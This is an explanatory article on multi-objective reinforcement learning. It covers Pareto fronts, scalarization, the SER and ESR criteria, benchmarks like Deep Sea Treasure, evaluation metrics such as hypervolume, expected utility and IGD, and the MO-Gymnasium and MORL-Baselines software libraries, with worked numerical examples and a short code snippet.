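# Software libraries and evaluation methods for multi-objective reinforcement learning

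## Scoring agents with several rewards, and the first standard tests (to 2011)

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to pursue several goals at once. A self-driving car, for example, should arrive soon and burn little fuel. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the program a single number to maximise, so anyone can rank two programs by comparing their totals. With several numbers there is often no clear ranking, because one car may arrive sooner while the other burns less fuel. Researchers therefore had to decide what counts as a good result before they could test for it, and they based the field's metrics, benchmark problems and software libraries on that decision.

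### From one reward to several

At each step in reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes the current state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. The standard mathematical model of such a task, the Markov decision process, consists of the states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, rewards, starting conditions and γ.

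A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) changes one item on that list. Each action now returns a vector of rewards, with one number per objective. The value vector of a policy π is the expected total of those vectors:

V(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) describes three situations in which merging the objectives into one number and using standard methods is impossible, impractical or unhelpful. It offers them in reply to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that a single reward signal can express any goal. In the first situation, nobody knows the right trade-off yet. For example, a transport operator buys pollution credits whose price changes constantly. Computing a new plan every day may take too long, so the operator prepares a set of plans in advance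 and picks one when the day's price comes out. In the second, users cannot put their preferences into figures, as when a new train line would spoil a beautiful view, and they find it easier to choose among real alternatives. In the third, the preferences are clear, but standard methods cannot handle their mathematical form.

All three involve a utility function, even if the user never states it. This function turns a value vector into one number expressing how much the user likes it. The simplest kind, linear scalarization, multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results. When the utility function is known from the start, a single-policy algorithm, which learns only one policy, is enough. When it is unknown, or when users want to see their options first, they need a multi-policy algorithm, which learns a set of policies.

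A multi-policy algorithm must discard bad policies without information about the user's preferences. The usual minimal assumption is that more of any objective is better, other things being equal. One policy then Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. No user who fits this assumption would want the dominated policy. The value vectors of the policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front.

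### The blind spot of linear weighting

An experimenter can try every weight and still miss policies on the front. Suppose three policies have value vectors (1, 5), (2.5, 2.5) and (5, 1). None dominates another, so all three are on the front. With weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, their weighted values are 5 − 4w, 2.5 and 1 + 4w. The first and last always add up to 6, so the larger of the two is at least 3, and no weight gives the middle policy the highest value.

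A user who cares about balance, and whose utility is the smaller of the two numbers, would score the policies at 1, 2.5 and 1 and choose the middle one. A search with linear weights would never find that policy, because on a graph its point lies below the straight line that joins the other two. The policies that are best for at least one set of linear weights form the convex hull, and the Pareto front can contain many more.

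Roijers and colleagues describe in detail a way around this. If a fair coin toss before each run decides whether to follow the (1, 5) policy or the (5, 1) policy, the average result is (3, 3), which dominates (2.5, 2.5). If users accept such random mixtures, an algorithm only has to find the convex hull. Roijers and colleagues conclude that the full Pareto front is strictly necessary only when users want several policies to choose from, may have non-linear utility functions, and rule out randomness.

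Their example of that setting is medical treatment. A policy that gives one patient strong relief with heavy side effects, and the next patient neither, can look excellent on average while serving both badly. Even without randomness, a policy can blend two extremes by alternating between them over time. With one state and three actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), alternating between the first two, starting with either, dominates always taking the third once γ exceeds 0.5. So which set of policies is right depends on the kinds of policy the experimenter allows, a detail that is easy to leave out of a paper.

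### Average outcomes and single outcomes

The patients' complaint raises the separate question of whether to average outcomes before or after applying the utility function. Scalarized expected return (SER) averages the outcomes and then applies the function, while expected scalarized return (ESR) applies the function to each outcome and then averages the resulting utilities.

Suppose again that utility equals the smaller objective. An even gamble between (10, 0) and (0, 10) has the average outcome (5, 5), so it scores 5 under SER. Under ESR it scores 0, because each possible outcome has a utility of 0. A certain (4, 4) scores 4 under both, so it is worse than the gamble under SER but better under ESR. The same happens with the coin toss in the previous example. If its two policies have certain outcomes, it scores 3 under SER but only 1 under ESR, which makes (2.5, 2.5) the best choice under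 ESR. With linear weighting, SER and ESR give the same score, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.

Roijers and colleagues recommend SER when the same user runs a policy many times and the results accumulate, and ESR when the policy runs only once or each run affects a different person. In 2013 they knew of no MOMDP research that used ESR, although they thought many real problems needed it.

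### The proposal of 2011

Early researchers had no agreed way to test multi-objective reinforcement learning algorithms. In *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued that systems should produce a set of solutions approximating the Pareto front. They showed that the common practice of merging objectives has fundamental limits for this purpose, and presented three benchmark problems with known fronts.

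In 2011, Peter Vamplew, Richard Dazeley, Adam Berry, Rustam Issabekov and Evan Dekker published the fuller proposal, *Empirical evaluation methods for multiobjective reinforcement learning algorithms*, in the journal *Machine Learning*. It was part of a special issue on testing existing algorithms rather than inventing new ones. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson and Littman (2011) argued that such tests were needed partly because expert judgement guides research well but cannot expose the experts' own mistaken assumptions.

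Vamplew's team found that researchers had proposed a number of algorithms and built a few applications, but had done very little rigorous testing of how well the algorithms performed or where they failed. The team divided the algorithms into two classes and proposed metrics and a test procedure for each. Roijers and colleagues later adopted this division as the split between single-policy and multi-policy methods. Vamplew's team also described a suite of problems with known Pareto fronts, and tried out their evaluation methods by comparing two learning algorithms.

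The two classes need different treatment because a single-policy algorithm produces one value vector per run, so an experimenter has to run it repeatedly with different settings to get a set. Vamplew's team did this with thresholded lexicographic ordering, which Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári introduced in 1998. The user sets a threshold for every objective except the last. The algorithm treats any value above a threshold as equal to the threshold, compares actions on the first objective, and moves to the next objective only to break ties. In the earlier example, a threshold of 2 on the first objective turns the three vectors into (1, 5), (2, 2.5) and (2, 1). The last two tie on the first objective, so the algorithm compares them on the second and chooses the middle policy, which linear weighting can never select.

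An experimenter can score an algorithm that learns a whole set of policies while it is still learning. *gTLO* (2022), which presents a deep-learning descendant of the thresholding method, interrupted learning every few episodes (complete runs of the task), tested the current policies, and computed the hypervolume of the results, a measure of how much of the space of possible outcomes the set dominates. One test episode per preference gives an exact score if the environment is deterministic, but scores need averaging if chance plays a part. *gTLO* also used a simulated metal-forming task with random friction. The friction could be set by hand during tests, so *gTLO* ran one episode for each combination of friction and preference. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) cites the 2011 paper for hypervolume and describes the measure as commonly used, which suggests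 that the proposal had spread.

Comparisons between the two classes need care. In *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) tested both kinds of set-up on a task with three solutions. One agent working through the solutions in turn matched the true front after about 150,000 steps, and three agents working in parallel matched it after about 50,000. If the second figure counts each agent's own steps, the parallel version finished sooner but used about as much experience in total.

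The suite included the four problems below. The figures come from *A Survey on Discrete Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* by Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2022), who also checked which benchmarks 14 publications had used, a sample they describe as far from exhaustive.

| Problem | Task | Objectives | State-action pairs | Publications using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Reach a valuable treasure in little time | 2 | 244 | 8 |
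| Resource Gathering | Bring home gold and gems past enemies that may attack | 3 | 400 | 3 |
| MO-MountainCar | Get a weak car up a hill | 3 | 108 | 2 |
| MO-Puddleworld | Cross a grid quickly without stepping in puddles | 2 | 1,600 | 0 |

The car and puddle problems originally had continuous states. Vamplew's team divided these into coarse grids (6 by 6 for the car) to limit the number of policies to check when establishing the complete front, even though this made the tasks simpler.

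### Deep Sea Treasure

The most popular problem in the suite is one of the smallest. A submarine starts in the top-left corner of a grid 10 squares wide and 11 deep. The seabed blocks part of the grid, leaving 60 positions the submarine can reach. It can move up, right, down or left. Every step gives a reward of −1 on the time objective. The reward on the treasure objective is 0 until the submarine reaches one of ten treasures, when it receives that treasure's value and the episode ends. Moves are deterministic, and a move into an obstacle leaves the submarine where it was. Episodes are limited to 1,000 steps.

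In the original version the treasures are worth 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74 and 124, and the more valuable ones lie farther away. The least valuable is one step from the start and the most valuable is 19 steps away. Each treasure, reached by its shortest route, is one point on the Pareto front, so the full front has ten points. Because the front is known, an experimenter can measure how much of it each algorithm missed, instead of only comparing algorithms with each other.

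Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé (2013) used the task this way in *Hypervolume-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, with Pareto sets from Vamplew's team. They trained agents with 11 pairs of linear weights, in steps of 0.1. Together, these agents found two of the ten treasures, worth 1 and 124. Agents using a non-linear rule, which scores a policy by its largest weighted distance from an ideal point, found eight with the same weights.

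Van Moffaert and colleagues describe the linear agents as stuck in local optima, and cite the 2011 paper for the finding that linear weighting misses solutions near non-convex parts of a front. The second explanation is better. A straight line from the smallest treasure to the largest rises by almost 7 units of treasure per step, and all eight treasures in between fall below it. No linear weights make any of those eight the best choice, so more training would not have helped.

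Deep Sea Treasure also suits thresholding. *An Empirical Comparison of Two Common Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Issabekov and Vamplew, 2012) compared the two most widely used methods across problems with different features. Roijers and colleagues report that the study found thresholded lexicographic ordering can fail if an objective with a threshold gives rewards before the end of an episode. In Deep Sea Treasure, a threshold on treasure is safe because the treasure reward comes only at the end, but a threshold on time would not be, because the time penalty applies at every step. A good result on this task is therefore weak evidence that the method works in general.

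### The case against the benchmark

In *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*, Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) found the task too easy. With 60 positions and four actions, an agent can store everything it needs in a table of about 240 entries, so it hardly needs a deep neural network. (Their 2022 survey counts 61 positions, which gives the figure of 244 above.) They also proved that any route that bumps into an obstacle is worse than the same route without the bump, and that running out of time is always worse than finding some treasure. An algorithm can therefore ignore large parts of the search space without losing anything.

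Their other complaints are about comparability and seem more damaging. A small task can still expose a bad algorithm, as the two-treasure result shows, but only if everyone runs the same task. Cassimon and colleagues found that treasure values differed between papers. One group had changed them to make the front convex, which removes the feature that defeats linear weighting. Another set of values was called Bountiful Sea Treasure. The 2011 paper's web link to the original suite no longer worked, though the 2022 survey links to an archived copy. Treasure values still vary in the current software library MO-Gymnasium. Its *Available environments* page lists two versions of the task with values from different papers, and in the version described on its *Deep-Sea-Treasure* page, the richest treasure is worth 23.7 instead of 124.

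Cassimon and colleagues built a replacement with three objectives: time, treasure and fuel. The submarine accelerates rather than moving one square at a time. It chooses an acceleration from −3 to 3 in each of two directions, which gives 49 actions, and it keeps its momentum, up to a speed of 5 in any direction. Each action uses fuel equal to the sum of the squares of the two accelerations, so hurrying uses more fuel. The agent sees its velocity and its position relative to each of the ten treasures, so it only has to learn how to reach them. Cassimon and colleagues put the upper limit at 7,260 states and 355,740 state-action pairs, compared with 240 pairs in the original.

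The new front has 25 useful points, because the submarine can reach the same treasure faster or with less fuel. The treasures worth 5 and 24 are no longer on it. Nine of the 25 points lie inside the convex hull, so linear weighting cannot find them. At a 26th point, the submarine sits still for 1,000 steps and burns no fuel. The paper excludes this point because it is useless, though optimal. The rules also let an agent exploit collisions, which stop the submarine immediately and use no fuel, so it could learn to brake by colliding.

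One of their arguments for the redesign is harder to accept. They describe the original task as an ESR problem and the new one as closer to SER, which they consider neglected, although Roijers and colleagues had called SER the standard criterion. But in the original task a fixed route gives the same result every time, so the average outcome equals the single outcome and the two criteria agree. The distinction matters only when something is random, such as the treasure locations, which the new software lets users change.

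Larger tasks are also harder to solve exactly. Finding the new front took an exhaustive search of more than 33 hours on 28 processors, for a problem that Cassimon and colleagues still call a toy. Such a search would be infeasible for a realistic task, which would therefore lack the known answer that made Deep Sea Treasure useful. The number of state-action pairs is also not a very good guide to difficulty because, as Cassimon and colleagues concede in the 2022 survey, it ignores how complicated the environment's dynamics are. The 2021 review ran no learning algorithms on the new task. It asked users to report results on the default settings alongside any custom ones, and to publish their full configuration in a machine-readable file.

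## How a set of policies is turned into a score: hypervolume, expected utility and other metrics (2011 to 2022)

When the Pareto front is not known, as it is in Deep Sea Treasure, researchers can only compare algorithms with each other. Two algorithms often return sets of policies that each suit some users better than the other set does. Pareto dominance cannot rank such sets, so researchers convert each set's value vectors into a single number and compare the numbers.

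Which of two sets scores higher can depend on the scoring method. Suppose one algorithm returns set A, {(1, 5), (3, 3), (5, 1)}, and another returns set B, {(4, 4)}. B's only policy dominates A's middle policy but neither of the outer two. Someone who wants balance should therefore choose B, unlike someone who cares about only one objective, who should choose A.

In *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Felten, Alegre and colleagues (2023) divide the available metrics into axiomatic metrics, such as hypervolume, which assume nothing particular about the user's utility function, and utility-based metrics, which usually assume that it is linear. Researchers had not agreed on which metric suits which problem, and they may never agree. Felten, Ucak and colleagues (2024) observe in *MOMAland* that reducing a set of policies to one number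 inevitably introduces bias, so researchers often report several metrics, some for convergence (how close the policies come to the best possible) and others for diversity (how varied the trade-offs are).

### Hypervolume and its reference point

Hypervolume is the size of the region that a set dominates, measured from a reference point r that stands for a bad outcome:

HV(S, r) = volume of all points p with r ≤ p ≤ v for at least one v in S

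The inequalities apply to each objective separately. With two objectives, each policy covers a rectangle with opposite corners at r and its value vector. The hypervolume is the area the rectangles cover together, counting overlaps once. The metric comes from multi-objective optimisation, and Felten and colleagues credit it to a 1999 work by Eckart Zitzler.

With the reference point at (0, 0), set B covers a 4 × 4 square, an area of 16. Set A's region is 5 high between 0 and 1 on the first objective, 3 high between 1 and 3, and 1 high between 3 and 5. Its area is 1 × 5 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 13, so B scores higher. Moving the reference point to (−10, −10) reverses the ranking without any change to the policies, because A then covers 11 × 15 + 2 × 13 + 2 × 11 = 213 and B covers 14 × 14 = 196.

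With the reference point at (−d, −d), A scores d² + 10d + 13 and B scores d² + 8d + 16. The difference is 2d − 3, so A scores higher once d exceeds 1.5. A reaches 5 on each objective and B reaches 4. The extra unit adds a strip of area that lengthens as d grows, while B's advantage in the middle keeps the same area. A distant reference point therefore favours sets with extreme policies.

With a close reference point, extreme policies can add nothing to the hypervolume. Suppose we add a fourth policy with value (0, 10) to A. With the reference point at (0, 0), its rectangle has no width, so A's hypervolume stays at 13, even though a user who cares only about the second objective would now get 10 instead of 5.

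The label "axiomatic" can mislead here. Auger, Bader and colleagues write in *Articulating User Preferences in Many-Objective Problems by Sampling the Weighted Hypervolume* that the hypervolume "inherently introduces a specific preference". In the example, whoever picks the reference point decides which kind of user counts for more.

Advice on choosing the reference point varies. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, say that the choice may be arbitrary. *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls for a careful choice of a lower bound on each objective. Felten and colleagues suggest estimating the worst possible return, for instance as r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min lists the lowest reward on each objective. This is the discounted total for an agent that receives the worst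 reward at every step forever. The bound is safe but can be far below any return an agent would actually get. With a time penalty of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, it equals −100, whereas the longest useful route in Deep Sea Treasure takes 19 steps and has a discounted time penalty of about −17.

Hypervolume has strengths. It rises with every new undominated policy that beats the reference point on all objectives, including policies that no linear weights would select. Without (3, 3), A's score from (0, 0) would fall from 13 to 9. Changing the units also doesn't affect the ranking if the reference point is converted too, because every area is multiplied by the same factor.

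Hayes and colleagues mainly object that hypervolume doesn't correspond to anything a user values. One new policy at the far end of an objective can raise it a lot even if hardly anyone wants that policy, while a valuable policy close to existing ones adds little. They also consider hypervolume inapplicable when the utility function is known to be linear, because policies that no user with such a function would choose can still raise it.

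### Scoring by what users gain

*Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms* (Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues, 2015) argued that researchers should compare algorithms by user utility and on a wide range of problems. Most comparisons until then had used a few limited benchmarks and metrics that did not directly express what the user gains. Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) made the broader case that researchers should work out what counts as a solution from what they know about the user's utility, instead of assuming that it is the Pareto front.

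Zintgraf and colleagues proposed two metrics. The first is expected utility. Draw a user at random, let that user pick the best policy in the set, record the utility, and average over many users. With linear utility functions, a user is a set of weights w, and the formula is:

EU(S) = average over w of [max over v in S of w·v]

Here w·v is the weighted sum of the objectives. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) notes that the metric is similar to the R-metrics, an older family from multi-objective optimisation.

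With weight w on the first objective, as in the earlier example, A's policies are worth 5 − 4w, 3 and 1 + 4w. A's best value falls linearly from 5 at w = 0 to 3 at w = 0.5, then rises linearly to 5 at w = 1. If all weights are equally likely, this value averages 4. B also averages 4, because it is worth 4 at every weight. The averages are equal even though A is better for users with w below 0.25 or above 0.75, and B is better for users in between.

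The second metric, maximum utility loss, looks for the user who suffers most from having S instead of a reference set Z:

MUL(S, Z) = max over w of [max over z in Z of w·z − max over v in S of w·v]

Z should be the true front. When that is unknown, Hayes and colleagues suggest pooling the results of all the algorithms compared. Pooling A and B and discarding the dominated (3, 3) gives Z = {(1, 5), (4, 4), (5, 1)}. A and B both score 1, but their largest losses affect different users. A's is at w = 0.5, for users who weight the two objectives equally, where the best utility is 4 in Z and 3 in A. B's is at w = 0 and w = 1, for users who care about only one objective, where the best utility is 5 in Z and 4 in B.

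To use these metrics, someone has to specify how users weight the objectives. If their weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, A's expected utility drops to 3.5 and B scores higher. Even with uniform weights, the result depends on the objectives' units. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* points out that objectives often have different units and scales, which makes numerical preferences hard to express. If the experimenter records the first objective in units a tenth the size, its values become ten times larger, and uniform weights give A about 25.7 and B 22.

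The choice of sampled weights can also affect the result. Using only the weights 0, 0.5 and 1 would give A an average of (5 + 3 + 5)/3 ≈ 4.33, putting it ahead of B solely because of which weights were sampled. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimated expected utility from 100 random sets of weights.

With linear utility functions, both metrics are also insensitive to policies that are never strictly best under any weighting. Removing (3, 3) from A would leave its expected utility and maximum utility loss unchanged, because that policy at best ties with the others. But a user whose utility is the smaller of the two numbers would drop from 3 to 1. Hayes and colleagues define both metrics for any family of utility functions. If every user followed the smaller-number rule, the full set A would score 3 and B would score 4. Researchers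 generally use weighted sums, which are easier to sample but leave the metrics insensitive to policies like (3, 3).

The additive ε-indicator, an axiomatic metric, does change when (3, 3) is lost. It is the smallest amount that must be added to every objective of every policy in S for S to match or beat each point in Z. It is 1 for both A and B, but 3 for A without its middle policy. A user with the smaller-number rule would also lose 3 relative to Z in that case. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) describes the indicator as a worst-case guarantee that gives no information about the expected loss.

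### Distance and spacing

Inverted generational distance (IGD) measures how far the points of a reference front lie from the nearest policy found. Felten and colleagues trace it to a 2004 paper by Coello Coello and Reyes Sierra and compute it as:

IGD(S, Z) = (1/|Z|) × √(sum over z in Z of the squared distance from z to the nearest v in S)

|Z| is the number of points in Z, and lower scores are better. A contains two of the three reference points exactly. The third, (4, 4), is at a squared distance of 1² + 1² = 2 from (3, 3), so A scores √2/3 ≈ 0.47. B contains only (4, 4), and the other two points are each at a squared distance of 3² + 1² = 10, so B scores √20/3 ≈ 1.49. A wins clearly where the utility-based metrics saw a tie, because IGD gives each reference point the same importance however many users would choose it.

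With a pooled reference front, the result also depends on which other algorithms are included in the comparison. Suppose a third algorithm finds a policy with value (6, 6), which dominates all the others and becomes the whole reference front. A's IGD is now about 4.24 and B's is about 2.83, so B scores better. Their maximum utility losses, which were tied, are now 3 for A and 2 for B. Neither metric can be compared between papers that use different reference fronts.

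Sparsity, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020, needs no reference point, reference front or weights. It measures the gaps between neighbouring values on each objective:

Sp(S) = 1/(|S| − 1) × (sum over objectives of the squared gaps between neighbouring sorted values)

Lower sparsity is better because smaller gaps give the user a finer choice. On each objective, A has the values 1, 3 and 5, with two gaps of 2. The squared gaps sum to 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16, and dividing by 2 gives a sparsity of 8. B has only one policy, so its sparsity is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Park and Sung (2025) point out in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that, for fixed end points and a fixed number of policies, the sum is smallest when the gaps are equal. For example, moving A's middle policy to (2, 4) would raise its sparsity to 10.

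Sparsity makes sense only beside a measure of quality, because a tight cluster of terrible policies scores close to 0, which is nearly perfect. Adding the policy worth (0, 10) to A raises expected utility from 4 to about 5.9 but worsens sparsity from 8 to 14. The benchmark *BEAVER* (2025) includes hypervolume, expected utility and sparsity.

The table collects the scores and adds a column for A without its middle policy.

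| Metric | Better score | What the experimenter must supply | A | B | A without (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Higher | Reference point | 13 | 16 | 9 |
| Hypervolume from (−10, −10) | Higher | Reference point | 213 | 196 | 209 |
| Expected utility | Higher | Distribution of users | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Maximum utility loss | Lower | Range of users, reference front | 1 | 1 | 1 |
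| IGD | Lower | Reference front | 0.47 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Sparsity | Lower | Nothing | 8 | Undefined | 32 |

Hayes and colleagues also criticize the coverage ratio, which treats the task as a search for known items. It combines the share of found policies that belong to the reference set with the share of the reference set that the algorithm found. A scores 2/3 and B scores 1/2 if only exact matches count. But the experimenter sets a tolerance for near misses, and at any tolerance above 25%, (3, 3) counts as a match for (4, 4) and A scores a perfect 1.

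### Two metrics on one dam

Hayes and colleagues compared metrics on a learning algorithm using a simulated dam. The agent observes how much water the reservoir holds and chooses how much to release. One objective penalises upstream flooding and the other penalises unmet demand for water. Average inflow is too small to meet demand, so the agent has to store water, which raises the risk of a flood.

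The algorithm, Multi-Objective Natural Evolution Strategies, adjusts a probability distribution over the weights of a small neural network, and each draw gives a different policy. In each of 30 iterations, it drew 50 policies, ran each one 10 times and averaged the returns. Measuring returns this way matters because an algorithm's own value estimates can be noisy or biased. The paper recommends a separate, thorough evaluation before choosing a policy from a set.

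Hayes and colleagues scored each iteration by hypervolume, measured from the worst return seen during training, and by expected utility with uniform linear weights. The two curves had similar shapes, and the algorithm settled after about 15 iterations. But at iteration 7, the new set of policies almost doubled expected utility while raising hypervolume by only 30%. They concluded that hypervolume goes up when a set improves but does not reflect the user's utility.

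The conclusion is right, but the percentages are weak evidence for it. A different reference point could have made the 30% much larger or smaller. For example, adding (4, 4) to set A raises its hypervolume by 38% when measured from (0, 0), from 13 to 18, but by only 2% when measured from (−10, −10), from 213 to 218. Percentages of expected utility similarly depend on where zero is set. Both objectives at the dam are penalties, so their weighted sums are negative, and "almost doubled" presumably means that the average penalty roughly halved.

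The same difficulty appears in *PRISM* (van der Knaap, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which reports both metrics for a simulated running robot. The comparison method reached 43% of the new method's hypervolume. Its expected utility was −1.5, against about 90 for the new method, and this gap can't be sensibly expressed as a percentage because one value is negative.

### Many objectives

With two objectives, hypervolume is easy to compute by sorting the policies and adding up the strips. With more objectives, the boxes overlap in ways that no single sorting order captures. The most direct method adds the volumes of all the boxes, subtracts the overlaps of every pair, adds back the overlaps of every three, and so on. That takes 7 terms for 3 policies and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Practical algorithms are far faster, but their running time still grows steeply with the number of objectives, and *On Generalization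 Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers have developed approximations. One approximation scatters random points in a large box and counts the share that the set dominates.

The choice of reference point also matters more. Park and Sung tested algorithms on a simulated road junction with 16 inbound lanes, where each objective is to reduce the waiting time in one lane. They compared an existing algorithm with a version that compresses the 16 rewards into 4 before learning. They set the reference point at −10,000 on every objective after seeing where most results fell once early exploration was over. To allow for outliers, they also reported results for two more distant points.

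| Reference value on each objective | Existing algorithm | With compressed rewards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10,000 | 4.4 × 10⁶¹ | 1.7 × 10⁶³ | 38 |
| −20,000 | 5.0 × 10⁶⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁶⁸ | 5.9 |
| −40,000 | 1.6 × 10⁷³ | 2.9 × 10⁷³ | 1.8 |

The new method wins all three times, which makes the ranking more believable than a single score would. However, the size of the lead means very little. With 16 objectives, a box that is 26% longer than another on every side has roughly 40 times the volume. If the reference point is farther away, the same difference in waiting times is a smaller share of each side, so the ratio shrinks.

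A third method, which compressed the rewards with principal component analysis, had a hypervolume of 0 with all three reference points. A policy adds nothing to hypervolume if it falls short of the reference point on even one of the 16 objectives, so a score of 0 doesn't show whether the policies fell slightly or far short. Park and Sung's version of expected utility, averaged over 15,504 sets of weights, can distinguish these cases. It was about −35,000 for this method and −2,000 for theirs.

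A fourth method, a variant of principal component analysis that allows no negative weights, beat the existing algorithm on hypervolume from every reference point but lost to it on expected utility, with −4,400 against −3,400. The results varied enough between runs that this reversal could be chance, but Park and Sung suggest that the existing algorithm had an advantage because it trains on weights spread evenly over all 16 objectives, and expected utility averages over such weights.

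## MO-Gymnasium and MORL-Baselines: what the libraries contain and what their first benchmark found (2022 to 2023)

Two papers can report the same metric and still not be comparable, because they ran different versions of a task or different code for the same algorithm. Until 2022, multi-objective reinforcement learning had no widely used software to prevent this. According to Felten and colleagues, some research groups published their code but often stopped maintaining it, which made repeating an experiment slow and error-prone. They add that benchmark tasks were not collected in one place, and that even small differences in a task's definition can change how well an algorithm performs. They also cite a 2020 study by Engstrom and others, which found that implementation details can affect results more than the choice of algorithm.

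In 2017, Peter Vamplew and six co-authors had tried to provide a shared collection of tasks with MORL-Glue. They wrote it in Java for problems small enough that an agent could store its estimates in a table. Few researchers adopted it, and by 2022 most of the field was working in Python with deep neural networks.

### From MO-Gym to MO-Gymnasium

*MO-Gym* (Alegre, Felten and colleagues, 2022) extended OpenAI Gym, a Python library that researchers already used. Gym gave single-objective tasks a common interface, so that any algorithm written for the interface could run on any task. MO-Gym kept the interface, changed the reward to a vector, and started with 14 tasks.

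The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2024) cover MO-Gym's later history. The foundation is a nonprofit that maintains open-source reinforcement learning software, including Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI Gym. It took over MO-Gym in January 2023 and renamed it MO-Gymnasium. Version 1.0.0 followed in June 2023. Felten and colleagues presented the library, which by then had more than 20 tasks, at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

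Development has since slowed. As of August 2026, the newest listed release was still 1.3.1, from October 2024. Some of the later entries fix bugs that affect results, such as an off-by-one error in discounted episode returns, so experimenters should report the library's version as well as the task's name.

### The interface

This short program moves the Deep Sea Treasure submarine one square to the right, first with the vector reward and then with linear weights:

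```python
import numpy as np
import mo_gymnasium as mo_gym

env = mo_gym.make("deep-sea-treasure-v0")
obs, info = env.reset()
obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(3)  # 3 = right
print(reward)   # [ 0. -1.]  no treasure, one unit of time

env = mo_gym.wrappers.LinearReward(env, weight=np.array([0.5, 0.5]))
obs, info = env.reset()
obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(3)
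print(reward)   # -0.5
```

The `step` function carries out an action and returns the new observation, the reward vector, two flags that show whether the episode has ended or run out of time, and any extra information. `LinearReward` is a wrapper, a layer of code that changes one feature of a task. It turns the reward vector into a weighted sum, so unmodified algorithms from popular single-objective libraries, such as Stable-Baselines3 and cleanRL, can train on the task. Repeating the training with other weights produces a set of policies, but this method can miss Pareto-optimal policies that are not optimal for any choice of weights.

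When the true Pareto front is known, the function `pareto_front()` returns it, which makes metrics such as IGD and maximum utility loss easy to compute. Release 1.0.1 fixed an error in the front for one version of the minecart task described below.

The "v0" in the task's name is a version number, which the developers raise whenever a change might affect an algorithm's performance. The lunar lander task, for example, went from v2 to v3 in October 2024. Version numbers prevent much of the confusion over differing tasks, but not all of it. The MO-Gymnasium page for Deep Sea Treasure describes an optional setting that changes the treasure map but not the version number, so two papers could both name `deep-sea-treasure-v0` and have used different treasure values.

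### What the tasks are like

In June 2026 the Farama Foundation's *MO-Gymnasium Documentation* listed 25 tasks in four families: grid worlds, classic control problems, simulated robots and a miscellaneous group. The tasks include three of the four problems from the 2011 suite in the first section's table, all except MO-Puddleworld. In the mountain car task, the agent now observes a continuous position and speed instead of a coarse grid.

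Deep Sea Treasure comes in three versions. The default takes its treasure values from a 2019 paper by Yang, Sun and Narasimhan and has a convex front, so it does not test whether an algorithm can find the solutions that linear weighting misses. The second, `deep-sea-treasure-concave-v0`, uses the original values. The third is a mirrored map, which the Farama Foundation's *Grid-World* page describes as a harder version of the concave one.

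Other tasks test different abilities:

- **Fishwood** has only two states. A fisherman can spend each step in the woods, with a 90% chance of a piece of wood, or fishing, with a 10% chance of a fish. He needs both to cook and eat, so a day with plenty of wood and no fish is worthless to him. The documentation labels it an ESR task.
- **Fruit tree** is a series of five, six or seven left-or-right choices that lead to one of 32, 64 or 128 fruits. Each fruit has a value for six nutrients, which makes six objectives.
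- **Minecart** sends a cart out to collect two kinds of ore while saving fuel. The mines yield random amounts, and the ore earns a reward only when the cart gets back to base, so an agent needs a lot of exploration to discover that mining is worthwhile.
- **Half-cheetah** is a simulated running robot with six joints. Gymnasium's usual version subtracts an energy cost from the robot's speed using fixed weights. The multi-objective version reports speed and energy separately and leaves the trade-off to the user.

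### The algorithms in MORL-Baselines

MORL-Baselines is the companion library of learning algorithms, all of which run on MO-Gymnasium tasks. The table lists the algorithms Felten and colleagues included in 2023.

| Algorithm | Approach | Result | Utility functions | Observations | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO Q-learning | Tabular | One policy, or a set if repeated | Linear | Discrete | Discrete |
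| Pareto Q-learning | Tabular | Set | Non-linear, SER | Discrete | Discrete |
| EUPG | Policy gradient | One policy | Non-linear, ESR | Discrete | Discrete |
| Envelope | Weight-conditioned | Set | Linear | Continuous | Discrete |
| CAPQL | Weight-conditioned | Set | Linear | Continuous | Continuous |
| PGMORL | Evolutionary | Set | Linear | Continuous | Continuous |
| PCN | Return-conditioned | Set | Non-linear, SER or ESR | Continuous | Discrete |
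| GPI-LS, GPI-PD | Policy improvement | Set | Linear | Continuous | Either |

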